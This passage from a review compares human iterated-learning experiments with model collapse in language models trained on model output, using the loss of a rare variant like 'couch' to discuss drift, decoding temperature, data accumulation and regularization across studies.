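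Morgan and Levy simulated chains of learners who each heard a phrase between 10 and 500 times. In the standard model, the number of times they heard it did not affect how fixed its word order became. Morgan and Levy then added a weak production bias, so that each learner shifts their estimate of how often one order is used away from 50% before speaking. The bias they used turns a 60% preference into about 60.6%.

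The shift is the same for every phrase, but its effects build up only for common ones. Someone who hears a phrase only ten times relies heavily on general expectations about word order, which undo most of the previous speaker's shift, whereas someone who hears it hundreds of times learns the shifted rate accurately and then shifts it again. With suitable settings, the model reproduced the overall spread of preferences in the corpus. Some common phrases could also settle in the order that general tendencies disfavour, as happened with *ladies and gentlemen*, which puts the word for women first.

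Morgan and Levy chose two of the model's settings to match the corpus, so the good fit shows only that a production bias could explain the pattern. That explanation agrees with evidence from single learners that people often know more variation than they produce. It also implies that plentiful data does not necessarily protect a minority variant. In this model, the rarer order of a common phrase is at greater risk than the rarer order of an uncommon one, because the more often a phrase is used, the more faithfully the bias in its use is passed on.

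### Learning from more than one person

Each learner in the experiments so far had only one teacher. Smith and colleagues suspected that this made accidental patterns spread unusually fast. If one speaker overuses *fip* with *giraffe* and another overuses it with *pig*, someone who hears both speakers will find little pattern with either noun.

They simulated chains in which 2, 5 or 10 people in each generation learned from the combined output of the whole previous generation. Markers disappeared more slowly and conditioning grew more slowly, and with 10 people per generation the original proportions were still fairly well preserved after five generations. They gave their learners a U-shaped prior less extreme than the one Reali and Griffiths had fitted (0.26 instead of 0.026), but report similar results with 0.1 and 0.001. A bias that nearly every learner shares may therefore have little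 visible effect on a community's language, at least for several generations.

An experiment with adults partly confirmed this. Smith and colleagues compared their ten chains of single learners with ten chains of pairs, in which each pair learned from the combined descriptions of the previous pair. Conditional entropy fell in both kinds of chain, but more slowly with pairs. Overall variation between the two markers, ignoring the nouns, fell at about the same rate in both. Learning from two people therefore slowed the conditioning of markers on nouns but did not measurably protect either marker from loss.

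In principle, learners could avoid the confusion by keeping track of who says what. In the simulations, learners who copied one particular speaker became regular as quickly as a single chain, although different speakers followed different rules. To test whether people do this, the experimenters attached each sentence in half of the paired chains to one of two cartoon aliens and later asked each learner to speak for one of them. The aliens made no difference, but nobody had told the learners that they would matter, and two aliens may be less noticeable than a difference in age or gender. But Smith and colleagues also describe experiments in which adults and six-year-olds heard speakers of different genders over four days. Both age groups learned the difference when each speaker used only one form, and both had more trouble when each speaker merely favoured one.

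### People who talk to each other

Conversation adds a pressure that is missing when people only learn a language and pass it on. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Perfors in which adults learned object names with meaningless, unpredictable endings. The most common ending appeared about 60% of the time, and people who only had to recall the names used it about that often. People who had to try to give the same names as another learner, whom they could not contact, used that ending about 80% of the time.

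When pairs of people communicate with each other in a new language, each tends to reuse what the other has just said, and some pairs end up with no variation. People who thought their partner was human, but were typing to a computer that kept using the original mix of variants, always kept some variation.

A person who uses both forms will move towards a conversation partner who uses only one, but that partner tends not to start varying. Once some speakers have dropped a form, conversation can therefore lead others to drop it too. Having several teachers slows this loss, but conversation counteracts that effect because speakers who have talked to each other give a learner more consistent data.

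### When a few learners have strong expectations

The proof that samplers converge to the prior assumes that they all have the same prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) simulated chains of learners with different priors. Half of the learners weakly expected people to follow a grammatical rule 67% of the time, and the other half firmly expected 9%. The average expectation was 38%, but the chain settled at 27%.

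In a more extreme case, 95% of learners had a flat prior and 5% were nearly certain that everyone follows the rule. Their average expectation was about 52%, yet learners in the chain followed the rule almost 80% of the time. The minority's prior carried as much weight as about a hundred observations, so the ten sentences they heard barely changed their expectations. The other learners' prior carried as much weight as only two, so they mostly copied what they heard, including the minority's sentences. When the learners were maximizers, nearly all of them had adopted the rule by the hundredth learner.

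Navarro and colleagues found the same imbalance in people. They asked 320 people who would be Australia's prime minister after the 2016 election, and gave each a suggestion from an imaginary friend who had been drinking. Most of the Americans followed the suggestion, while the Australians mostly chose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend had said. In chains simulated from these answers, Turnbull became the most common answer once only 10–20% of the people in a chain were Australian.

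Strongly biased learners don't always shift the average. If those on each side are equally firm, their effects cancel out. In five of six simulated populations with a continuous range of biases, the average barely moved.

A small group firmly attached to a minority variant such as *couch* could keep it in use among people who have no preference, but an equally firm group that avoids the word could lead those people to stop using it.

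The proof also holds only if learners understand where their data come from. Navarro and colleagues simulated jurors who all had the same prior, a 60% lean towards one side, and who each saw the previous juror's vote. The jurors treated that vote as new evidence, even though the previous juror had sat through the same trial, and the share of votes for that side rose to 67%.

### What a series of models would have to match

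In the human benchmark, the number of unpredictable alternations falls from one learner to the next, either because a variant disappears or because each variant becomes tied to a context. Researchers comparing a series of language models with this benchmark would need to measure conditional entropy within each model as well as the overall share of the minority form. The benchmark comes mostly from adults learning tiny languages in chains of five, and it applies to words and grammatical markers, since unpredictability rose in the coin chains.

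In these chains of human learners, the rarer form did not generally decline. In the plural-marking experiment, some chains dropped the rarer marker and others used it more, so its average share stayed about the same. With the prior that Reali and Griffiths fitted, a word that starts at 10% would take over completely in roughly one chain in ten. If many separate series of models all lost the same minority form, they would differ from these human chains.

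## Loss through sampling and decoding when models train on model output

In the simplest self-training loop, each language model learns only from text that the previous model wrote, and nobody picks out the better text. *Couch* can disappear from this loop because it happens to be missing from a sample or because the decoding settings favour *sofa* every time a model writes. In large samples, chance changes word frequencies so slowly that a common word is unlikely to disappear. Decoding can reduce the frequency of *couch* to nearly zero within five model generations, and larger samples don't prevent this.

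### How chance removes a variant

Suppose that a model has learned the 90/10 mixture perfectly and writes N sentences that mention this piece of furniture. The next model sees only those sentences and reproduces whatever proportions it finds in them. If p is the share of *couch*, the chance that all N sentences lack it is

(1 − p)^N

If *couch* starts with a 10% share, a sample of ten sentences has a 35% chance of leaving it out entirely. With a hundred sentences the chance is about 0.003%, so *couch* will almost certainly survive the first round, although its share will typically change by about three percentage points. The next round starts from the new share. Over many rounds the share changes at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, until it reaches 0% or 100% and can no longer change. With a starting share of 10%, *couch* has a 10% chance of being the word that remains.

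Biologists call this neutral drift. Blythe (2011) proposes it in *Neutral Evolution* as a null model for language change that linguists should be able to reject before crediting a variant's success to some advantage. Under pure drift, every variant but one eventually dies out, but several can coexist if speakers sometimes produce a form other than the one they are copying. Blythe points out that the prior of Reali and Griffiths's learners has this effect because it gives a missing word some chance of coming back.

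One measure of diversity is the chance that two random sentences use different words. For two competing words, this is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of sentences that use one of them, so a 90/10 mixture gives 18%. Each round of sampling N sentences multiplies the expected value of this measure by (1 − 1/N).

| Starting from 10% *couch* | N = 100 | N = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in its share in one round | 3 points | 0.13 points |
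| Expected diversity left after ten rounds | 90% | 99.98% |
| Rounds until expected diversity halves | 69 | about 34,700 |

N is the number of times writers choose between the two words, so it is far smaller than the number of tokens in the corpus. A corpus of trillions of tokens would still probably contain many more than 50,000 such choices for a common pair of words, and no developer will release 34,700 successive models.

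Rare forms are more exposed. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that a word that occurs c times in the original corpus survives k rounds with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−c/k)

The formula gives a word that occurs 5,000 times at least a 99.3% chance of lasting a thousand rounds, but for a word that occurs five times, the lower bound is only 39% for ten rounds. A dialect construction that appears in a handful of documents could therefore vanish by chance. However, the proof counts each word separately, whereas a neural network that has learned a construction in one context may also produce it in others.

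### Samples that keep growing

Sampling error need not eliminate minority variants, even in the long run, if the training sample grows fast enough from one model to the next. Each round of sampling adds an error whose variance is inversely proportional to the sample size. If the sample doubles every round, the total variance is at most twice that of the first round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that slower growth than doubling is enough, but that the sample must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. If the learner's estimates are substantially biased, the sample must grow faster still.

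Chains of Bayesian learners can manage with much less. Griffiths and Kalish's proof that such a chain forgets its first language assumes that every learner hears the same amount of data. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, let the amount increase and found that logarithmic growth is enough to preserve the first language when learners choose from a fixed list of languages. In the earlier two-language example, where the mostly-*couch* language has a prior of 40%, their formula gives every learner at least a 95% chance of keeping that language if the first learner hears 29 words, the hundredth 58 and the millionth 116.

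The requirement is mild because the chance of confusing two distinct languages falls exponentially as the data increase. When learners estimate a quantity that can take any value, Chazelle and Wang also require the sample size to grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. A model that learns how often people say *couch* is closer to this case than to choosing between distinct languages.

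### What decoding adds

All of this assumes that a model writes with the probabilities it has learned. A temperature T below 1 raises the odds in favour of *sofa* in each round from R to

R^(1/T)

At T = 0.8, odds of 9 to 1 against *couch* become about 15.6 to 1, and its share falls from 10% to 6%. If the next model learns that mixture perfectly and is also sampled at 0.8, the share falls to 3.1%. By the fifth generation it is about 0.12%. At T = 0.95 the share falls more slowly, to 5.5% after five generations and about 0.2% after twenty.

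More data cannot prevent this, because every model has already learned its training text without error. More data also could not prevent the effect of the much weaker production bias in Morgan and Levy's simulations of word order. Always choosing the likeliest word removes more variation than maximizers do in a human chain, because a maximizer who has settled on the *sofa* language still says *couch* one time in ten.

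Nucleus sampling can remove a variant suddenly. With a top-p of 0.95 and no change in temperature, a 90/10 split between *sofa* and *couch* stays the same. If the temperature is also lowered to 0.8, *sofa* reaches 94% in the first round and nearly 97% in the second. That exceeds the 0.95 threshold, so nucleus sampling then excludes *couch* completely.

Chance can also push a word below this cutoff. If a model learns from 100 choices, there is about a 6% risk that *couch* makes up 5% or less of them, and a top-p of 0.95 would then remove it from the next model's output. With 50,000 choices, the risk is negligible. To avoid both kinds of loss, a developer could generate training text at a temperature of 1 without truncation, but some of that text may be incoherent, which truncation was meant to prevent.

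### The first experiments with closed loops

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues first described model collapse in 2023 and published its best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in 2024. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the improbable parts of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original. The first part of their mathematical argument is about drift, which occurs because a finite sample will sometimes leave out a rare event.

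In their main experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens in the training set, the model generated the next 64, and these continuations became the next model's training data. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, began at 34 on real Wikipedia text and rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. The ninth generation responded to a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

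However, the models in this experiment generated text with beam search rather than plain sampling. Beam search follows several promising continuations at once (five in this case) and keeps the most probable. Later models produced more text that was likely under the first model, as expected from sharpening, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Errors were therefore building up as well, and the experiment can't show what effect drift alone would have had.

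Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, ran six rounds of training with a larger model, OPT-350M, on three writing tasks. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of the model only on the previous model's output. They measured the share of three-word sequences that were distinct and how much sentences differed in grammatical structure and in meaning, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

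| Task and decoding | What varies | People | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (top-p 0.1, temperature 0.3) | Word sequences | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Grammar | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts (0.5, 0.5) | Word sequences | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Grammar | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories (0.9, 0.7) | Word sequences | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
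| | Grammar | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

The models' range of meanings stayed about the same, but their range of word sequences narrowed, as did their range of grammatical structures in two of the three tasks. Losing minority variants would produce roughly this pattern, although none of the three measures tracks a particular variant or tests whether context predicts its use.

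All three decoding settings would remove a 10% variant with a single competitor from the first model's output. In the story task, most of the lexical loss had already happened by that first output. Guo and colleagues argue that decoding is not the deciding factor, but checking this would require a run with plain sampling. They also found that adding fresh human stories to the story loop in every round, equal to a tenth of the original set, helped very little, and that discarding the fifth of the model's texts that a grammar filter scored lowest made the decline worse.

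*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) has the clearest comparison of decoding methods. Its example is a set of photographs of healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing to show which is which. A model that always picks the most likely label will call everyone a nurse, and the next model will learn from those labels. A model that samples its labels will keep the original proportions.

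To test this on text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 passages from the web. In each round they added 1,000 new human passages and 4,000 passages completed by the latest model, and kept everything from earlier rounds. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.9, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Quotation marks are a sign of repetitive text here, so their number indicates how stable the loop was but is weak evidence about minority forms.

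A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to minority forms. The program labelled people in photographs of everyday activities and always chose the most probable answer. In activities where about 70% of the people were labelled as women in the human data, the first program gave that label 90% of the time. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%, or 95% when half of the new labels in each round came from people. Where men were the majority, the bias towards labelling people as men grew. The minority label became rarer in both cases, whereas drift favours neither label.

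### Keeping the old data

Shumailov's and Guo's experiments mostly replaced the training data each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers have no reason to do this. Human text stays on the web when model text is added, and training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third.

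Researchers trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. In some series this collection replaced the previous one, and in others the researchers added it to all the earlier ones. Replacement made the models steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story. With accumulation, prediction error stayed level or fell for every model size and at temperatures of both 0.3 and 1.0. Larger training sets alone do not explain this, because purely synthetic sets of the same growing size still led to decline, though a slower one.

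A proof for linear regression shows why. If each round's data replace the previous round's, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller fraction of the whole and disturbs the next model less, so the total error stays below a fixed limit. For the same reason, accumulation almost eliminates drift. If the original hundred sentences stay in the pool and each round adds a hundred more, the loop loses less than 1% of its expected diversity, however long it runs.

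Accumulation is much less effective against sharpening. The following calculation assumes that every model samples text at a temperature of 0.8, that each round adds as much text as people originally wrote, and that the next model learns the proportions exactly.

| Round | Share of *couch* in the output if each batch replaces the last | If all text accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 4.5% |
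| 5 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 10 | about one in 800 million | 1.8% |

The human sentences with *couch* never leave the pool, but they make up a shrinking share of it. A steady supply of new human text would stop the decline. If half of each round's training text came from people and the rest from the latest model, *couch* would settle at about 3.7% of the output. If people wrote only a tenth, it would settle at about 0.5%.

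Taori and Hashimoto prove a general limit on bias: if each round adds m human examples and k model examples, a bias can never exceed (m + k)/m times the error that a single round of training introduces. When four fifths of the new examples come from models, the limit is five times that error. The proof requires that this error does not grow as the data increase, and in their quotation-mark experiment the bias under beam search exceeded the estimated limit.

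Barzilai and Shamir (2025) show in *When Models Don't Collapse* that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard statistical conditions, even as the human share shrinks towards zero. They also construct cases outside those conditions in which collapse is arbitrarily fast, even though the original data remain. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the share of synthetic data a training loop can tolerate depends on the task.

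### How the human text affects the outcome

Losses also differ between kinds of human writing. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran loops of 20 generations on Twitter posts, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, using models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each round added new human and synthetic texts to a pool, and each new model trained on a sample from it. In the largest set of tweets, almost nothing changed when a sixteenth of the new texts were synthetic. Quality and variety of meaning fell further as that share rose to a half, but little further beyond that.

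They then divided four of the datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two loops on each. Clusters with more varied wording lost more quality and more variety of meaning, while those with better writing lost less. When a model learned from all three platforms at once, 18 of the 21 reliable relationships were between human texts and model texts of the same kind. This suggests large amounts of human text on Wikipedia would do little to protect a form that people use mainly on Reddit.

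When models were trained in loops on tweets by US senators, the proportion of politically extreme tweets fell on both the left and the right, and neutral tweets became more common. Opinions are not variants in the linguistic sense, because they serve different functions, but the rare opinions at both extremes did decline.

### One human example in every round

A result published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026 seems to make collapse very easy to prevent. The preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), studies exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the biased coin. It shows that a single data point from outside can prevent collapse even when the model generates all the other data, however much there is. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* describes this as adding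 one human-made data point to the training data, but the theorem requires an outside point in every round.

With M self-generated examples, chance shifts the share of *couch* by an amount whose variance is proportional to 1/M. One outside example pulls the share back towards the human rate, also in proportion to 1/M. The result holds because both effects weaken at the same rate as M grows, so the balance between them stays the same.

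For a choice between two words, their formula gives a Beta distribution, the same family that Reali and Griffiths used for priors. If each round includes m human examples, of which a tenth on average say *couch*, the long-run share of *couch* follows

Beta(0.2m, 1.8m)

With one human example per round, the average share is the correct 10%, but the share is below 1% about 46% of the time, and *couch* is the more common word about 5% of the time. The loop avoids collapse only in the sense that a missing word can always return. With ten human examples per round, the share is below 1% about 1.5% of the time, and with a hundred it stays within a few points of 10% most of the time.

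The theorem also describes what happens over a very large number of rounds. In simulations by Jangjoo and colleagues, the time to collapse without outside data grew in proportion to M. With 50,000 examples per round, neither the collapse nor its prevention by outside data would be noticeable in any realistic series of models.

An outside example also protects only the choices it contains. If the human sentence always uses *sofa*, the loop still loses *couch*, and one sentence can hardly include every alternation in English. More seriously, the theorem assumes that models write with exactly the probabilities they have learned. At a temperature of 0.8, each round reduces the share of *couch* by a fixed proportion, however large M is. One human sentence among 50,000 is far too little to offset that, so *couch* would survive almost only in the human sentences.

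Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks, which have far more adjustable weights than classical statistics assumes, work in a very different regime. Roudi told Live Science that the next step is to find out whether the principle holds for larger models.

### Low test loss can hide a missing variant

Researchers disagree about whether these loops collapse partly because they define collapse differently. Xu and colleagues make this point, citing a 2025 position paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, *Model collapse does not mean what you think*. That paper also argues that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions. Suresh and colleagues count a model as collapsed if it forgets one word. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for a marked rise in test loss, the average error in predicting human text that the model has not seen. The same loop could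 meet the first definition but not the second.

Test loss barely changes when a model underestimates a single variant. If a model comes to give *couch* a probability of 1% instead of 10%, its loss rises by about 0.2 bits, on average, each time a human writer chooses between *couch* and its alternative. If that choice occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the average loss rises by about two millionths of a bit per token. Thousands of such increases together might be detectable, but nobody could tell from the total which variants had gone.

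Test loss also depends on a model's probabilities before decoding. A model can give *couch* its correct probability of 10% and still never write it if users set top-p to 0.9. Test loss did not rise in the accumulating loops that ran at a temperature of 0.3. But at that temperature, a model that has learned the 90/10 mixture writes *couch* about once in 1,500 choices, so after five rounds the word's share of the accumulated text would have fallen from 10% to about 1.7%.

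There is some direct evidence of this kind of loss, though it comes from images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a series of models on photographs of faces. Test error rose much more slowly with accumulation than with replacement. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include smaller details such as glasses and accessories.

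In another experiment by Taori and Hashimoto, dogs made up half of the pictures and were nine times as common as any other category. After 90 rounds in which 80% of the new labels came from models, the classifier was 1.6% more accurate, because it had ten times as much data. It also labelled 0.8% more pictures as dogs. The shift was small, but checking only the accuracy would have missed it.

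## Language models' own learning biases across generations

Chance and decoding can remove *couch* from a series of models even if every model learns its training text perfectly. But a model might also learn a more regular pattern from a 90/10 mixture, as many people do. To look for this bias, some researchers put examples in a model's prompt and see what it produces, and others train models repeatedly on model output. In both kinds of experiment, models have drifted towards common or regular forms, sometimes strongly. Most of the training experiments used decoding settings that favour likely words, so it is still uncertain how much of the drift comes from learning.

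### Plural endings for invented nouns

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two OpenAI models a task that psychologists had designed for adults and children. The models read short paragraphs containing nine invented nouns. Some of the nouns took the plural ending *-ka*, and each of the others had its own ending. The models then had to supply plurals for six new nouns. The task tests in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from its prompt while its weights stay the same.

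Five of the nouns took *-ka* in one version, and only three did in the other. In both versions these were the most frequent nouns, so *-ka* made up most of the plurals.

| Share of *-ka* | Five nouns take it | Three nouns take it |
|---|---|---|
| In the plurals they read or heard | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults, on new nouns | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

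On average, o3-mini stayed very close to the input, which Ma and Xu interpret as probability matching. But its individual runs, like the adults, were split between those that always used *-ka* and those that rarely or never did, so many runs were more regular than they appear from the average.

GPT-4o ran at a temperature of zero, so it always gave its most likely answer. If it had learned the proportions in the input, it would have used *-ka* every time. It used *-ka* far less often, so it had neither learned those proportions nor exaggerated the majority form. When the experimenters asked about the pattern afterwards, GPT-4o did not correctly name *-ka* as the regular ending in any run. The fifteen runs in each version used only three orderings of the paragraphs, five times each. Repeats of the same prompt should give almost identical output at zero temperature, so the effective sample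 is smaller than fifteen.

The experiment provides little evidence about free variation, because every noun the models had read about kept the same ending throughout. But it shows that two models from the same company can generalize very differently from the same few hundred words.

### How a slight preference could take over

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, offer a theory of what happens when such learners form a chain. They divide each generation into three phases:

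1. Imitation: a new learner starts from the prior and updates it on the previous learner's output.
2. Interaction: the learner uses what it has learned in some task, which rules out the hypotheses that fail.
3. Transmission: the learner picks the most probable hypothesis that remains and generates data from it for the next learner.

One proof shows that after enough generations the learner puts all its probability on a single hypothesis, a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that can do the task. If the task rules out no hypotheses, a language the learners favour only slightly could become the only one left.

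The result depends on the third phase. Griffiths and Kalish's samplers only return to the prior, so a 60% expectation leads to a 60% share. Ren and colleagues assume learners who maximize, and their proof also replaces the data that a learner happens to hear with an average over everything the teacher might say. Such a learner picks the language h with the highest value of

(1/m) log P(h) + average of log P(d|h)

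where m is the number of examples and d is a single example from the teacher.

In the earlier two-language example, the prior for the mostly-*sofa* language was 60%. If the teacher speaks the mostly-*couch* language, the second term is higher for that language by 1.76, in natural logarithms, while the first term is higher for the *sofa* language by only 0.41/m. The learner therefore keeps the *couch* language, however few words the teacher says. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only a local peak of the prior. When maximizers heard two words each, the *sofa* language reached a 95% share only because small samples were sometimes misleading. The prior has a steadier effect when hypotheses vary continuously, as estimates of how often people say *couch* do, because each learner can then shift a little, though the shift becomes smaller as m grows.

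It is also unclear why a language model sampling at a normal temperature should count as a maximizer. Ren and colleagues argue that when a model reads enough examples from a copy of itself, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that produced them, so sampling and maximizing give the same answer. But this argument applies only when the examples are decisive, and then the model's prior bias hardly affects which hypothesis it chooses.

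### Chains of prompts

Ren and colleagues tested the theory on a puzzle called ACRE, in which some objects turn on a light. A rule labels each of five objects as on, off or undetermined, which gives 243 possible rules. In each generation, a model read some examples, wrote a rule and used it to produce new examples for the next copy of the model. The researchers ran these chains with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7b. Over the generations, nearly all of the probability concentrated on one rule, and this happened faster at lower temperatures.

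To plant a bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction, irrelevant to the puzzle, about turning off the screen after the experiment. They tried six versions of this hint. When the original examples gave only weak evidence, five of the six made the chains almost certain that the screen was "off". Stronger evidence in the examples slowed the bias or stopped it from taking over.

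In chains that only imitated, the rules also drifted away from the examples they started from. The final rules from one version of GPT-3.5 fit an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. When a separate program checked each rule against those examples and the model revised it, the average rose to 7.7.

In another experiment, closer to word choice, Ren and colleagues had a model repeatedly write 20 acronyms, using its previous 20 as examples. They counted an acronym as easy if it was also a fairly common English word. When four of the original 20 acronyms were easy, about 94% were easy by the end. Easy acronyms became more common because the model was biased towards them. A model's bias can therefore favour a form that is rare in its input, as long as the form is common in the rest of what the model has learned.

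When only two of the original 20 acronyms were easy, easy ones made up an average of 44% of the final set. This made the mix of easy and hard acronyms more diverse, raising its entropy from 0.47 to 0.99 bits. Such a chain can increase diversity when its starting data are more lopsided than the model's prior, at least until the favoured form dominates. Acronyms for different phrases are not variants of one another, but the same could happen with words that are variants.

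### Using a chain to measure expectations

If a model behaved like a sampler, a chain would reveal its prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used this idea to study GPT-4. In one task, they gave the model the results of ten coin tosses and asked it to predict the share of heads in another hundred. A program then drew ten new tosses at the predicted rate, and GPT-4 predicted again from those. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, at a temperature of 1.

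GPT-4's coin chains started with 30%, 50% or 70% heads, and most ended with predictions of nearly all heads or nearly all tails. Zhu and Griffiths point out that this resembles human chains in which people learn two names for one object. In Reali and Griffiths's coin chains, people mostly moved towards an even split instead. GPT-4 seems to have treated a coin much as people treat a pair of names, though Zhu and Griffiths did not test it on names.

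The predictions spread from three starting rates to both extremes, so variety fell within each chain but increased between chains. GPT-4 did not change, because nobody trained it. A form that disappears from a chain of prompts is therefore lost only from the output, and a new chain can begin with the full range of possibilities.

Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether the priors they recovered could predict other judgements. They asked GPT-4 how strongly a protein affected a gene, and compared its answers with those of a Bayesian model. For proteins that switch a gene on, the correlation was 0.86 with the recovered prior and 0.85 with a flat prior. For proteins that switch a gene off, the recovered prior gave a higher correlation than the flat prior (0.79 against 0.72) but a slightly larger typical error.

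### Limits of the comparison with a prior

Mathematical models of human chains use a fixed prior, normally the same for every learner. A language model's bias is less stable. One irrelevant sentence about a screen changed it, so it depends on both the model and the prompt. It also depends on earlier data, since a pretrained model's preference for common words comes largely from trillions of tokens of text. A developer who pretrains the next model on a different mixture of text therefore gives it a different starting point.

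Fine-tuning does not follow Bayes' rule either. Bayes' rule fixes how far a given amount of evidence should move a learner, but a developer can make the same text count for more by training on it three times instead of once. Decoding can also add a preference that the model never learned, whereas a Bayesian speaker follows its chosen language exactly.

A comparison can still be useful. If every learner in a chain starts from the same weights and trains in the same way on the same amount of text, the starting weights play much of the role of a prior.

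Smith, Kirby, Guo and Griffiths, who had all worked on iterated learning, made this comparison in a one-page letter to *Nature* in September 2024, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*. Studies of human transmission suggest that communication limits the drift towards simpler languages. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with simulated Bayesian learners who name four objects. The simplest language, which used one name for everything, had about 60% of the prior probability, and it took over when the learners only imitated one another. When they also had to tell each other which object they meant, languages that combined a part for the colour with a part for the shape took over instead.

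### Ten generations of LLaMA-2 and Mistral

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked for these effects in models whose weights change. They started with 50,000 passages of mostly human text and two base models with about 7 billion weights each, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations, which became the training data for the next. They trained each new model from the original base model instead of the previous one, so changes could pass down the chain only through the text.

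The study tracked 50 grammatical constructions, divided into four groups by frequency. By the tenth generation of LLaMA-2, the rarest group had kept 32% of its original entropy and the most common group 88%. From generation five on, clefts, such as *it was the cat that broke the vase*, stayed at or below half of their original level. Simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted to the end. These constructions serve different purposes, so the losses could partly reflect changes in the topic or kind of text the models produced.

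The past tense is a closer parallel to competing variants, since *swam* and *swimmed* would mean the same thing. In a set of 200 English verbs, irregular forms declined by 42.7% over the ten generations. *Wringed* was replacing *wrung* by generation three, but *goed* did not appear alongside *went* until generation ten. The overall share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%, and ended between 85% and 89% in all five repetitions. Results were less consistent across human chains that learned two plural markers, and some chains increased their use of the rarer marker.

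In human text, however, *swam* is overwhelmingly the usual past tense of *swim*, and *swimmed* is the very rare minority variant. The models extended a general rule to verbs that are exceptions to it, as children do when they say *goed*, so the rare form of each verb gained at the expense of the common one. This is regularization, but it would not show up in a count of lost minority variants.

Guo, Wu and Yiu's result is also the best evidence in this group of studies that models bring a bias of their own. Their main runs used a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.8, which would have favoured *went*, the likelier form in normal English, over *goed*. When they raised the temperature to 1.0, regular forms still rose to 81%, an increase about three quarters as large as in the main runs. They do not report a run without the top-p cutoff. Their measure would also rise if the models used more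 verbs that are already regular, and the totals do not separate that from the spread of forms like *goed*.

In another condition, a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored every passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. Only the highest-scoring 70% went on to the next generation. Irregular forms then fell by 15.3% instead of 42.7%. Discarding 30% of the passages at random made almost no difference.

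Guo, Wu and Yiu conclude that the filter works like the need to communicate. A simpler possibility is that the scoring model, which was trained on human text where people write *went*, gave lower scores to passages with *goed* and so brought knowledge of standard English back into the loop. A scorer from a different family, Flan-T5-XL, gave similar results on a measure of sentence structure, which suggests that the filter did not just select text in the style of LLaMA-2. But Flan-T5-XL was also trained on human text, so it could have had the same bias towards standard English.

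They consider that measure of structure, which they call compositionality, the most important. It measures how closely similarity in meaning corresponds to similarity in grammatical form. Without a filter, it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation three and then fell to 0.31. They had predicted this pattern from the human studies, in which learners first make a language more systematic and then oversimplify it if nobody needs to communicate. To check whether the early rise came only from tidying messy human text, they repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already regular. Compositionality still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54.

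The direct comparison with people is weaker. Guo, Wu and Yiu report that the models' losses closely match human data, with an R² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But according to the caption of their graph, that figure measures how well a line fits the models' own results. The human line has a similar slope, but it comes from Morgan and Levy's published work, and no people did the models' task. The two lines also seem to show opposite patterns. Morgan and Levy found that word order is most fixed in common phrases, while in the models rare constructions lost the most variety.

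Another of their measures points away from the conclusion they draw from it. The Zipf exponent, α, describes how quickly word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. The word at rank r has a frequency proportional to

r^(−α)

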